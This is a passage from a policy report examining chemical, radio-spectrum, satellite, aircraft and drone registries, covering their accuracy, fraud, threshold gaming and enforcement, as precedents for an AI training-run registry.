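GAO recalculated the distances in a random sample of filings and concluded that at least 2,700 sites, or 44% of those with a toxic chemical, had reported the wrong distance, and that at least 1,200 had reported one that was too short. These figures are from the bottom of the statistical range; GAO's central estimate was that 4,173 of 7,749 sites had reported the wrong distance. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was at least 2.4.

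Many of these errors were probably honest. Homeland Security told firms to use an EPA calculator but, unlike the EPA, did not let them allow for walls and drains that would contain a leak. The department's checking was a more serious fault. It had all the data it needed to calculate the distances itself, but it verified them only at sites it had already rated high-risk, so a site that escaped that rating by understating its distance also escaped the check.

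The practical damage may have been small. Homeland Security reran its risk assessment on GAO's sample and found one site that it might have put in the wrong group. From that result, GAO estimated that 85 sites nationwide might be in the wrong group, though possibly as many as 543. The department planned a new form that would calculate the distance automatically, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that the department had introduced a quality review of what firms reported.

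Outsiders can compare Toxics Release Inventory filings with physical measurements. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from EPA pollution monitors. Plants had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls in pollution. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants that don't have to report.

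Their second test looked for invented numbers. In many natural collections of figures that span several orders of magnitude, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of figures that begin with the digit *d* as

log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30% begin with 1 and under 5% begin with 9. People who make up or guess numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. Where monitor readings for a chemical showed the usual decline from 1 to 9, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports to show it too. For lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, they did not, and the researchers concluded that plants were not reporting those emissions accurately.

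Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, later applied the same law to lead and found signs that reporting had become more accurate. We can learn little about deliberate understatement from either result. If every plant reported half its true figure, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant doesn't change the pattern. The test is good at detecting guesswork, but detecting consistent understatement requires an independent measurement.

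Such measurements have become more common. Oil & Gas Watch, a news site, covered a study that used air monitors to check what refineries had reported to another EPA database, the National Emissions Inventory. The researchers found that some refineries had understated their benzene emissions by as much as 28 times.

Errors can also make a plant look worse than it is. ProPublica investigated a case in the Toxics Release Inventory that looked like flagrant misconduct with severe effects on health, and found that none of it was true. The figures were public, but nobody had acted on them. The EPA does screen the inventory for oddities, such as sudden large changes, quantities that a firm repeats for years, and figures that differ from the firm's reports to other EPA programmes, according to the agency's *TRI Data Quality*. These checks are inexpensive and most would work for any registry, but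 they can only detect entries that look unusual.

### Staying below a quantity threshold

These registries all have quantity thresholds, so a firm can avoid having to file by holding or using slightly less. Direct evidence of this is scarce because a site that keeps 9,900 pounds to stay under a 10,000-pound threshold does not file and so does not appear in the data.

In 2008, the environmental economist Lori Bennear estimated indirectly that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the fall in toxic releases reported by Massachusetts plants. Part of the apparent improvement may have come from plants that dropped out of the data but kept polluting. Some of these plants may have used less of a chemical for ordinary business reasons, so the 40% figure is an upper limit on the distortion and does not show how many plants aimed for the threshold.

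Homeland Security treated similar behaviour as an achievement. Its officials told Congress that more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or changed their holdings of listed chemicals since CFATS began. A firm that halves its stock of ammonia to avoid paperwork makes its neighbours safer, but moving half the stock to a warehouse across the road may avoid the paperwork without reducing the danger. A quantity threshold works fairly well when the hazard shrinks with the quantity and the law counts related stocks together.

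Facilities can also avoid regulation through exemptions, which may matter more in practice. OSHA's main chemical safety standard exempted retailers, and for years the agency counted any firm that made more than half its income from sales to end users as a retailer. This exempted West Fertilizer, although it held more than three times the threshold quantity of ammonia. When OSHA narrowed the definition in 2015, the fertiliser industry estimated that over 3,800 more facilities would have to comply.

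### Declarations that inspectors check

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stricter checks on accuracy. Member states must declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them, as well as civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then measure declared stocks, take samples, watch the destruction of weapons and regularly inspect a selection of the civilian plants. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared weapons stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes.

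Checking that a declaration is complete is harder, even for inspectors, as Syria showed. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW doubted that the declaration was complete and in 2014 set up a team to examine it. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, and by late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and resolved seven. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW had also found the Syrian government responsible for another sarin attack, in April 2017, nearly three years after the last of the declared chemicals left the country.

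Inspections helped expose the gaps. Samples from declared sites contained traces that the declaration did not account for, which gave the team specific questions. But a government that wanted to keep a site secret could give late or inadequate answers for a decade. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, whether declared or not, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it had information about more than 100 suspected sites beyond those Syria had declared.

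Syria is an extreme case because it was at war and had an obvious reason to lie, but it still shows the limits of inspecting only listed sites. Such inspections can make the list more accurate, but inspectors will learn about other sites mainly from clues, defectors or intelligence.

### From filing to safety duties

CFATS is the American registry closest to the idea of a floor. The same regulation created the filing and the heavier duties, and officials used the filings to decide which sites had to meet those duties. The department did not start inspecting sites for compliance with their approved plans until September 2013, six years after the programme started. Of the first 69 sites with completed inspection reports, 34 had not put in place all the security measures they had promised. The department could fine them up to $25,000 a day, but chose to work with each site instead.

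Congress then let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. Homeland Security could no longer require Top-Screens, inspect sites against their security plans or check workers' names against the terrorist watch list. It offered voluntary advice instead. The old entries remained, but firms no longer had to report new stocks, so the list grew less accurate. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme.

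Congress ordered the Risk Management Program in 1990 after a series of major chemical accidents in the United States and abroad, and there is little sign that the 1986 inventories prompted it. The explosion in West, Texas, also led to new rules. In August 2013 President Obama ordered agencies to improve chemical safety and share their data, and the Office of Management and Budget traces the EPA's 2017 amendments to that order.

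Most of those amendments never took effect. According to the EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency paused the main provisions, repealed or weakened several in 2019, and restored many in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to loosen the rules again, including those on when a firm must study safer technologies. It expects this to save firms roughly $235 million to $242 million a year. By August the public comment period had closed, and the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule before the end of the year.

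The sites changed less than the rules. In January 2016, The Texas Tribune (2016) reported the Safety Board's finding that 83% of the 40 Texas facilities storing fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate were still within a quarter of a mile of a home. The Board also urged the EPA to add the chemical to the Risk Management Program, but the Board can only make recommendations, and the EPA did not add it in 2017, 2019 or 2024.

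## Radio spectrum registries: from filing to licensing

The American chemical programmes added heavier duties to a filing duty, but radio law went further and replaced the filing system. In 1927 Congress scrapped a system in which any qualified applicant could put a station on the official list, and created a commission to decide who could broadcast. This is the clearest case of a filing duty being replaced by real control, so it matters whether the list helped bring about the commission or only failed before it.

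### A licence that the government had to grant

In 1912 radio mostly carried Morse code between ships and the shore. The Radio Act of that year made it a crime to send signals across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. An offender could be fined up to $500 and lose the apparatus. Each licence named the station's owner, location, purpose, wavelengths and hours. Congress wrote the operating rules into the Act, including one that reserved wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres for the government.

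Congress called the document a licence, but it worked as a registration because the Secretary could not turn down a qualified applicant. The House committee that recommended the bill explained that it gave him no discretion over licences but "provides for an enumeration of the wireless stations", much like the official listing of some 25,000 merchant ships.

This was adequate until stations began broadcasting to the public, in November 1920. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) reproduces figures showing 28 broadcasting stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later. Two neighbouring stations on the same frequency drown each other out. If their frequencies differ slightly, a receiver also produces a tone equal to the difference, so stations 2 kilohertz (kHz) apart cause a steady 2,000-hertz whistle. Engineers wanted at least 10 kHz between channels,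 which left room for about 95 in the broadcast band of 550 to 1,500 kHz. Canada had six of these channels and the United States had 89, too few to give each of the 576 stations its own, however accurate the list of stations was.

### Two defeats in court

Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, tried to limit access to the airwaves. The Intercity Radio Company had sent telegraph messages from New York under a series of licences since January 1920. When the last one expired in November 1921, Hoover refused to renew it because he could not find a wavelength the company could use without disturbing other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered him to issue the licence. The judges held that he could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference, but could not refuse a qualified applicant.

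Hoover used the powers the court had left him to open more channels, give the clearest ones to large broadcasters and make other stations share time. He also processed new applications very slowly, and in November 1925 he defied the ruling and stopped granting them. Anyone who wanted a channel now had to buy a station that already had one. The *Chicago Tribune* had bought a local station for $50,000 in 1924. When the Chicago Federation of Labor asked for a free licence, the department replied in January 1926 that every channel was taken. A witness told Congress that buying a station would cost the union $250,000.

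A dispute with the Zenith Radio Corporation ended this arrangement. Zenith's licence allowed it to broadcast from a Chicago suburb for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting at other times and on 329.5 metres, one of the Canadian channels. The government prosecuted, but in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found for the company, although nobody disputed what it had done. The judge reasoned that Congress had given the Secretary no power to add rules of his own and no standard for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric.

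Hoover did not appeal. He asked the Justice Department what powers he had, and the acting Attorney General, William Donovan, replied on 8 July 1926 that Hoover had very few (opinion reprinted in Kahn, *Documents of American Broadcasting*). Stations still needed a licence, but Hoover had to issue one on request. He could not limit a station's power, its hours or the length of its licence, and a broadcaster could move to almost any wavelength it liked.

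### Seven months of open entry

Hoover gave up trying to control the band and urged the industry to regulate itself. Stations changed frequency, moved and raised their power as they pleased. Kahn puts the number of new stations at about 200, while a member of the commission that later took over said 250. A magazine had counted only about 75 by December, but more appeared before the new law passed.

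| Date | Broadcasting stations | What the Secretary could do |
|---|---|---|
| December 1921 | 28 | License stations, all on one or two wavelengths |
| December 1922 | 576 | Refuse licences in practice, without legal authority |
| August 1924 | 533 | Choose wavelengths, under the Intercity ruling |
| March 1927 | 732 | Nothing since July 1926 except issue licences |

The last figure comes from the first annual report of the Federal Radio Commission (1927). Of the 732 stations, 129 were broadcasting between the authorised channels, so each interfered with the channels on both sides as well as its own. By another count, 41 stations were on Canadian channels or overlapped them. One commissioner compared the sound listeners heard to a peanut roaster.

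The Radio Act became law on 23 February 1927. It created a five-member commission that could grant a licence only if a station would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Broadcasting without permission now carried a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison. In May 1928 the commission told 164 stations that it would close them unless they showed that they met this standard, and more than 60 disappeared as a result. Under the 1912 Act, the government could not have closed any of them on such grounds.

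### Did the register lead to the commission?

Hoover's improvised controls made the weak 1912 Act tolerable and so probably delayed a stronger law. Everyone at the first national radio conference, in 1922, agreed that the Act was inadequate, and Hoover repeatedly asked Congress for a new one. He recalled in his memoirs that members kept answering, "it is working well, so why bother?" Supporters of a minimum AI registry could cite this history as a success, since the United States started with a list and had a powerful regulator fifteen years later, but the probable delay makes it a less favorable example.

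The breakdown was only part of the cause. The House passed a radio bill on 15 March 1926, a month before the Zenith ruling, and the Senate passed its own on 2 July, six days before Donovan's opinion. The chambers disagreed about whether the Secretary or a commission should be in charge. Months of radio interference most likely pushed them to settle this disagreement, which they might otherwise have left unsettled for years.

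The Federal Radio Commission got limited help from the register's existing records. It complained that the files showed the power and hours applicants had asked for, not what they used. Some files did not show whether the station was operating. The commission therefore sent every broadcaster a questionnaire and required sworn statements in the new applications. These, together with reports from government radio supervisors, gave it a usable picture within six weeks. The commission was able to collect the facts quickly once it could refuse a licence to anyone who withheld them.

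The old list's one lasting effect was to protect the stations on it. On 24 April 1927 the commission gave a temporary permit to every broadcaster that held a licence under the 1912 Act. It said that interference could not end until at least 400 stations had gone off the air, yet it began by finding places for all 732. Congress had already passed a resolution in December 1926 requiring licence applicants to waive any claim to a wavelength based on prior use. An AI registry would need a similar provision, so that a developer could not treat years of unchallenged filings as permission to continue.

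### The case for property rights

Some economists think Congress should have replaced the register with property rights instead of licensing. In *The Federal Communications Commission*, Coase (1959) argued that interference arises when nobody clearly owns a frequency. Similar chaos would follow if some people could grow wheat in a field while others parked on it, and owners prevent this by excluding others. He argued that the government could define rights to frequencies, sell them to the highest bidder and let the owners trade them, without having to judge which programmes served the public.

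Hazlett found that Congress had understood the option of property rights in spectrum, although Coase thought it had not. The trade in stations before 1926 already worked much like a market, and in the autumn of that year an Illinois state court began to turn custom into law. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, sued a rival that had moved to within 40 kHz of it. The judge ruled in the *Oak Leaves* case that WGN had a right to its frequency because it had been there first, and ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kHz away. Hazlett argues that Congress then rejected property rights deliberately. Established broadcasters got protection from new competitors, and politicians got influence over a powerful medium. The Overcoming Bias post *Hazlett's Political Spectrum* quotes his later book, in which he accuses Hoover of setting off the chaos himself to win new powers.

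The accusation about Hoover is hard to prove. His decision not to appeal is consistent with it, but he had also lost twice in court and had been asking for a better law since 1922. In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) offer another explanation for Congress's choice, quoting lawmakers who feared that a few rich owners would buy up the stations and control what Americans heard. Representative Luther Johnson said that anyone could start another newspaper, but nobody could add a station to a full band. Congress also barred foreigners from holding broadcasting licences. This would have left station owners with fewer possible buyers, so Moss and Fein reasonably doubt that the owners had lobbied for it.

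Coase's proposal had more success later. The government began auctioning some licences in July 1994 and had sold 27,484 of them for $52.6 billion by the end of 2008, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011). So the 1927 licensing system was not the only possible successor to the register. The alternative is less promising for AI. Stations that interfere with each other can bargain because each knows who is harming it, but most of the people a dangerous model might hurt would not be other developers and could not negotiate beforehand.

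### Filing for satellites that may never fly

*Oak Leaves* gave priority to the first user of a frequency, whereas the international system for satellites gives it to the first to file. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the Master International Frequency Register, in which governments record the frequencies and orbits that their satellites use. Companies file through a government, and the ITU checks that each filing fits the technical rules and the agreed uses of each band. It does not assess whether the project is sensible or funded.

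In most bands, a government that files later must negotiate with those that filed earlier to avoid interfering with their satellites, even ones that do not yet exist. Each government has seven years after filing to bring its frequencies into use. Filing costs very little compared with building a satellite, and an early place in the queue can be valuable. As a result, the register fills up with entries for satellites that may never exist, which is the opposite of the problem with clinical trials and chemical sites.

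Tonga had about 100,000 people and no satellites when it filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit between 1988 and 1990. A satellite in this orbit stays above the same point on the equator. Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that then ran most international satellite links, objected that Tonga meant to profit from positions it did not need. Tonga eventually settled for six and leased positions to foreign operators.

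Recent filings are far larger because companies now plan constellations of many small satellites in low orbits. In 2021 Rwanda filed for about 330,000 satellites. Andrew Falle and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that governments had filed for more than a million satellites, in over 300 constellations, between 2017 and 2022. In December 2025 China filed for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. An operator may have good reasons to file for more satellites than it expects to launch, and some of these plans are serious, but readers of the register cannot tell which ones.

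For years a government could secure spectrum rights for a whole constellation by putting one satellite in orbit. In 2019 the ITU's member states agreed on a series of later deadlines for deploying the rest of the satellites in constellations that use the main commercial bands.

| Years after filing | Satellites that must be in orbit | Penalty for falling short |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | The filing lapses |
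| 9 | 10% of the constellation | The entry shrinks to ten times the number in orbit |
| 12 | 50% | The entry shrinks to twice the number in orbit |
| 14 | 100% | The entry shrinks to the number in orbit |

If an operator filed for 10,000 satellites and had 300 in orbit after nine years, its entry would be cut to 3,000. To avoid cuts to its two entries, China would need about 19,300 satellites in orbit by the end of 2034, which is more than all the working satellites in orbit when it filed. Officials need little judgement to apply these rules, since anyone with radar or a telescope can help to count satellites. But a speculative filing can hold its place for seven years before any satellite has to be in orbit.

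A training-run registry would attract speculative entries only if filing brought some advantage. Filing might bring one if a future law exempted runs registered before a certain date, or if a government used the registry to allocate scarce electricity. In either case, entries for planned runs should expire unless the developer confirms by a set date that the run has begun.

### Finding an unlicensed transmitter

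A radio station cannot reach its audience without sending out a signal that inspectors can also receive. With a directional antenna, an inspector can measure the direction from which the signal is strongest. Two such measurements from different places give two lines on a map, and the transmitter is where they cross. If the inspectors are a distance *b* apart, and the signal arrives at angles *α* and *β* to the line between them, the transmitter's distance from that line is

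*b* × sin *α* × sin *β* ÷ sin(*α* + *β*)

For inspectors 5 km apart and angles of 60° and 70°, this gives a distance of about 5.3 km. An error of one degree would move the result by roughly 100 metres, enough to identify the wrong building. Inspectors therefore drive closer and measure again, then check the register to see whether a station at that place and frequency has a licence. Training a model doesn't require a radio broadcast, but it uses a great deal of electricity.

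Finding a pirate station does not necessarily stop it. The studio may be miles from the transmitter, which is often on the roof of an apartment building and cheap to replace. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which succeeded the radio commission in 1934, sent warnings, imposed fines that it struggled to collect and occasionally had equipment seized, but stations returned. In 2020 Congress passed the PIRATE Act, which raised the maximum fine to $2 million and ordered yearly sweeps of the five worst-affected cities. Inspectors must go back within six months to check whether stations have restarted. The FCC has also warned landlords that they may be liable if they knowingly let pirates use their buildings.

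In March 2023 the commission proposed its first fines under the Act. The largest, about $2.3 million, was for two brothers who ran a station called Radio Impacto 2 in Queens, New York. They had been broadcasting for years, even though they had been fined before and US marshals had seized equipment. Inspectors had known where to find them, but no penalty had been strong enough to keep them off the air.

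Inspectors can also face more violators than they can pursue. In 1977 about 14 million Americans had licences for citizens band radio, a short-range two-way service popular with truck drivers, and as many as 6 million others used it without one. The FCC could locate their signals like any others, but most were brief, many came from moving vehicles, and it could not pursue millions of people. In 1983 it stopped requiring individual licences for the service.

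## Aircraft and drone registries: identity, ownership and fraud

An aircraft displays its registration in large letters on the outside, whereas radio inspectors have to trace an unlicensed signal to its source. Airports, insurers, lenders and foreign governments ask for the registration, so an owner can do little with an unregistered plane. The United States has had much more trouble registering drones, which hobbyists can fly without dealing with any of these institutions.

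### Nationality and airworthiness

The international rules come from the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944. An aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it, and it cannot be validly registered in two countries at once. On international flights it must display a mark made up of a nationality code and its own letters or numbers. American marks begin with N, British with G and French with F. Each country decides whose aircraft it will register, but it must tell other members on request who owns a particular aircraft.

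Registration identifies an aircraft but does not show that it is safe to fly. The aircraft also needs a certificate of airworthiness, which is a licence because officials can refuse it if the aircraft's design or condition does not meet the required standards. The country of registration must issue this certificate or accept one from another country, so an owner who chooses a register also chooses a safety regulator.

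The United States introduced aircraft registration and safety licensing together, in the Air Commerce Act of May 1926. The Act required aircraft in interstate and foreign commerce to be registered, and it required the Secretary of Commerce to rate them for airworthiness and to examine pilots. Because registration did not come before safety licensing, the history of American aircraft registration can't support the argument that a registry grows into something stronger.

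### Entries that nobody updated

In July 2010 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule to clean up its aircraft register. The FAA estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate. Owners were supposed to report when they sold or scrapped a plane or changed address, but many had not, and the agency could not correct a record until they did. The errors mattered because manufacturers and the FAA use the register to send safety directives, and the police use it in investigations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2010).

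The FAA ended every existing registration in stages over three years, starting in March 2011. Owners had to register again and then renew every three years. By 2018 the register held 294,221 aircraft, about 18% fewer than before. Many of the missing entries were probably for planes that no longer existed or had left the country, though the fleet may also have shrunk a little.

The right interval between renewals depends on how fast entries go out of date. Suppose that a share *r* of them does so each year, that owners report nothing between renewals, and that renewals come every *T* years. The average share of outdated entries is then roughly

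*r* × *T* ÷ 2

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to extend the registration renewal period for noncommercial private aircraft from three years to seven. GAO's *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020) warned that the change could reduce the benefit of renewal. If 4% of registrations go out of date each year, about 6% will be wrong on average with renewal every three years and about 14% with renewal every seven.

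### False names and other people's planes

Renewal removes entries that owners have forgotten, but a dishonest owner can renew on time. GAO found that the FAA checked whether forms were complete, signed and consistent with earlier bills of sale, but generally not whether the applicant existed, owned the aircraft or could be reached at the address given. FAA officials replied that the law requires them to register any eligible aircraft but not to verify what applicants write.

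GAO described several fraudulent registrations that were accepted. One applicant registered a plane to a company with two members, using a stolen identity for one and "John Doe" for the other. The registration lasted about a year, until an investigation into aircraft operating abroad exposed it. In another case, an aircraft broker forged signatures to register more than 20 planes that belonged to other people, then used the certificates to support a $3 million bank loan. One of the real owners could not fly his plane for two years. In a third case, an American company registered a plane for people with ties to Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel, who were not eligible to register it themselves.

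The registry office caught none of these cases. Drug and aviation security agents uncovered the stolen identity, the bank discovered the broker's fraud, and law enforcement had learned of the cartel's purchase from its own information. GAO chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common fraud is.

Its broader check of addresses found that about 25,000 registrants, or 9%, had an address that did not match the postal service's records, and that over 2,000 gave only a mail drop with no physical address. Some of the errors were the FAA's own. It revoked the registrations of five aircraft in 1971 but did not take them off the register until 2019.

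Checking costs money, but the FAA had charged the same $5 fee since 1964. Keeping up with inflation would have raised it to $41 by 2019. At about 71,000 applications a year, a $5 fee brings in roughly $355,000, enough to pay for only a few investigators.

### Trusts and shell companies

An accurate registry entry can also conceal who benefits from an aircraft. American law generally allows only citizens, permanent residents and companies that meet certain tests to register one. A foreigner can meet this requirement by transferring legal title to an American bank or trust company, which, as trustee, registers the plane in its own name. The foreigner may keep the entire financial benefit, as long as foreigners hold no more than a quarter of the power to direct or remove the trustee. A company with too many foreign shareholders to qualify can similarly use a voting trust, which gives those shareholders'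 votes to an American.

Businesses use trusts and shell companies for ordinary reasons such as tax and financing, but these structures also make it difficult to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns and controls the aircraft. GAO estimated that in 2018 the register included about 3,300 aircraft in trusts for foreigners, 4,200 belonging to companies with voting trusts, and 2,300 belonging to likely shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. These groups may overlap.

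Registration papers can reveal little about who really owns a plane. In 2010, an American bank used a trust to register a plane for a company in the British Virgin Islands, whose contact address was a post office box in Switzerland. The directors of two other companies had signed the trust agreement illegibly, without printing their names. The beneficial owner was a rich foreigner who gave up the plane to the US government in 2019, in a settlement with no finding of wrongdoing.

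Hidden owners also cause problems when nobody has tried to deceive the registry. A foreign government seized one American-registered plane on drug trafficking charges and flew it for nearly a year before it crashed. The FAA wrote to the owner several times, but the only address it had belonged to a registered agent (a firm that accepts legal papers for other companies), and the agent refused the letters.

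GAO tested how useful the data could be to investigators by looking for five warning signs, such as an agent's address or a match with a sanctions list. Over 17,000 registrations had at least one sign, and about 90% of those had only one. GAO stressed that none of the signs proved fraud, but they could help officials decide where to look. However, most of the information about trustees and shareholders was in scanned documents that the FAA could not search in bulk.

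In 1988 Congress ordered the FAA to collect driver's licence and tax numbers to improve identification. In 2005 the agency decided not to collect them, partly because it would have had to restrict access to records that aircraft buyers relied on. An open register helps honest buyers but cannot safely include identity numbers. GAO proposed giving different users different levels of access, which would also suit an AI registry that recorded the people behind a developer's subsidiaries.

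The FAA accepted all 15 of GAO's recommendations. By December 2025 it had completed four and part of a fifth, according to GAO.

| Recommendations | Number | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of fraud and plan a response | 3 | Done |
| Make ownership documents searchable | 1 | Done |
| Share owners' notices of international flights with law enforcement | 1 | Partly done |
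| Collect and verify the identities of owners | 3 | Open; the FAA is considering a rule |
| Raise fees to cover the cost of checking | 1 | Open; the FAA is considering a rule |
| Link related owners, check sanctions lists, and find and act on signs of fraud | 4 | Open |
| Discipline dealers and formalise cooperation with law enforcement | 2 | Open |

The four completed items concern planning and filing. Since December 2022 the FAA's online system has used an outside service to verify applicants, but it does not permanently save most of the information they submit. Congress turned many of the open recommendations into legal duties in May 2024. When a registry starts by accepting filings without checking them, it can evidently take a long time to add checks, even if the agency agrees that it should.

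### Borrowing another country's flag

Each country sets its own conditions for registering aircraft, so an owner who expects scrutiny in one can register in another. In a well-documented case from the 1990s, Viktor Bout, a Russian arms dealer, ran a fleet of cargo planes from the United Arab Emirates and registered many of them in Liberia. Liberia's government, weakened by civil war, could not supervise aircraft based thousands of miles away. United Nations investigators connected Bout's network to arms deliveries to African wars under embargo.

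In March 2001 the UN Security Council demanded that Liberia ground the aircraft on its register until it had updated the list and disclosed who owned each one. This drastic remedy covered honest owners too, and it did not put the arms dealer Viktor Bout out of business. His associates had also used the registers of Swaziland, the Central African Republic and Equatorial Guinea. In 2004, companies linked to him were flying supplies for American forces in Iraq.

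The American register attracts foreigners partly through its high safety standards. GAO notes that many owners and lenders prefer it for these standards, its large aircraft market and its low fee. A country can therefore have strict safety standards for aircraft but lenient rules on who owns them. An AI developer could likewise choose a country without a registry for its training run, though it would need a suitable data centre there, not just paperwork.

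### Who asks for the registration

Crewed aircraft have a high rate of registration, probably more because of insurers, lenders and airports than because of FAA inspectors. Jones Day's *Aircraft Re-Registration Requirement Takes Effect* (2010) warned that an owner who lets a registration lapse may lose insurance cover. Alan Armstrong Law, another firm, complained that the renewal rule exposed owners to repossession by banks. Lenders also record their claims on aircraft with the same FAA office, so they have their own reasons to want the aircraft registered. Airports use the registration mark to bill for landings.

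Foreign governments can be the most effective enforcers of registration rules. After Western sanctions in 2022 required leasing companies to take back their planes from Russian airlines, Russia let the airlines put the planes on its own register. Hundreds of them were already registered in Bermuda, which suspended their airworthiness certificates. The airlines could keep flying them inside Russia, but on most routes abroad they risked having the planes turned away or seized.

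All of this evidence is indirect. GAO studied only registered aircraft, so its audit doesn't estimate how many crewed planes fly unregistered. But the contrast with clinical trials suggests that compliance depends partly on whether outsiders demand it. Researchers registered their trials in large numbers once journals required it, but many ignored the duty to post results, which few outsiders asked for.

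Outside demand does much less to make registry entries accurate. An insurer or bank usually wants to see a valid certificate and may not ask how the FAA verified it. The broker's bank took more than a year to discover that his certificates were fraudulent. A rule requiring AI customers or cloud companies to ask for a registration number would have the same weakness, since they could confirm that an entry existed without knowing whether it was true.

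### Drones: a list, a lawsuit and a radio signal

A hobbyist can buy a drone without a loan and fly it from a garden without insurance. In December 2015, as sales rose, the FAA began requiring owners of drones between 0.55 and 55 pounds (0.25 to 25 kg) to register. They had to give a name, a physical address and an email address, pay $5 and put the registration number on the drone. Owners who failed to register risked up to three years in prison, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*. About 760,000 hobbyists registered within a year and a half, according to *That Won’t Fly*, a briefing by the law firm Kelley Drye.

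John Taylor, a model aircraft enthusiast in Washington, DC, challenged the FAA's drone registration rule in court. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making rules about model aircraft. The agency argued that older laws already required every aircraft to be registered and that it was only starting to enforce them for models. In May 2017 the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument and struck down the rule for recreational drones (Justia's summary of *Taylor v. Huerta*, 2017).

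Congress reversed the outcome that December. The new statute, quoted by the law firm Rupprecht Law, restored the old rule in a single sentence. The dispute had concerned the FAA's powers, not the merits of registering drones, and lawmakers settled it in seven months. An agency that set up an AI registry under its general powers would risk a similar defeat, and lawmakers might not reverse it as quickly.

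The FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) reports that more than two million drone owners had registered by January 2021. Congress had asked the agency for a measure of compliance, and the agency answered that it tracked registrations, calling each one "an act of compliance". But a compliance rate also requires an estimate of how many owners should have registered, because the number of registrations could rise while the share of owners who complied fell. The FAA generally advised people it caught flying unregistered drones instead of fining them, unless they had endangered other aircraft or flown near crowds or in restricted areas.

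Drone registrations expire after three years, which keeps the list from filling up with discarded drones. The trade site Unmanned Airspace quotes FAA figures showing about 1.07 million commercial drone registrations up to the end of 2025, of which about 424,000 were still active. Some drones with lapsed registrations may still be flying.

A drone's number is of little use to people on the ground who cannot read it, so in January 2021 the FAA issued another rule, Remote ID, which requires most drones to identify themselves by radio. The drone broadcasts an identification number, its position and its speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Built-in equipment also broadcasts the operator's position, while an add-on module broadcasts the takeoff location instead. The police can look for the operator at the broadcast location, or have the FAA match the number to a name and address in the registry.

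Drones come closer than crewed aircraft to showing that a basic registry can be a foundation for later checks. The government started with a simple list and later added a technical way to check it, by having drones broadcast identifying numbers. Those broadcasts would be much less useful if the FAA had no names to match to the numbers.

Drone operators had to comply with the FAA's Remote ID rule by September 2023, although the agency did not enforce it until March 2024. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. It draws on *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) by ASSURE, an FAA-funded group of universities, which placed receivers near airports and other aviation hubs and analysed more than 6,000 flights.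 These rates are rough, because a Remote ID receiver cannot detect a drone that broadcasts nothing, and some of the data came from before enforcement began.

Rupprecht Law examined the registered drones made by four manufacturers. About 62% of them, or 4,612 drones, appeared not to comply with Remote ID. The figure covers only those manufacturers, but it suggests that many owners who register their drones do not meet the technical requirement that was added later.

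Range is another limitation. The ASSURE receivers worked reliably within about a mile and almost never beyond ten, so covering a city would take many of them. The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet, which would have avoided this problem, but dropped the idea because of practical difficulties.

Police had trouble using even the signals they could receive. GAO found in *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) that state and local forces knew little about Remote ID. To get the owner's name, officers who picked up a drone's number had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and had other duties. The agents typically replied within 48 hours. By then the flight would be long over, and all seven police agencies that GAO asked said they needed the answer in real time.

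Access has since improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration directly. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Justice Department chose not to take part. In March 2026 FAA staff showed state and local police how to use an app that displays registration data for drones flying nearby. GAO still lists Homeland Security's own app as unfinished.

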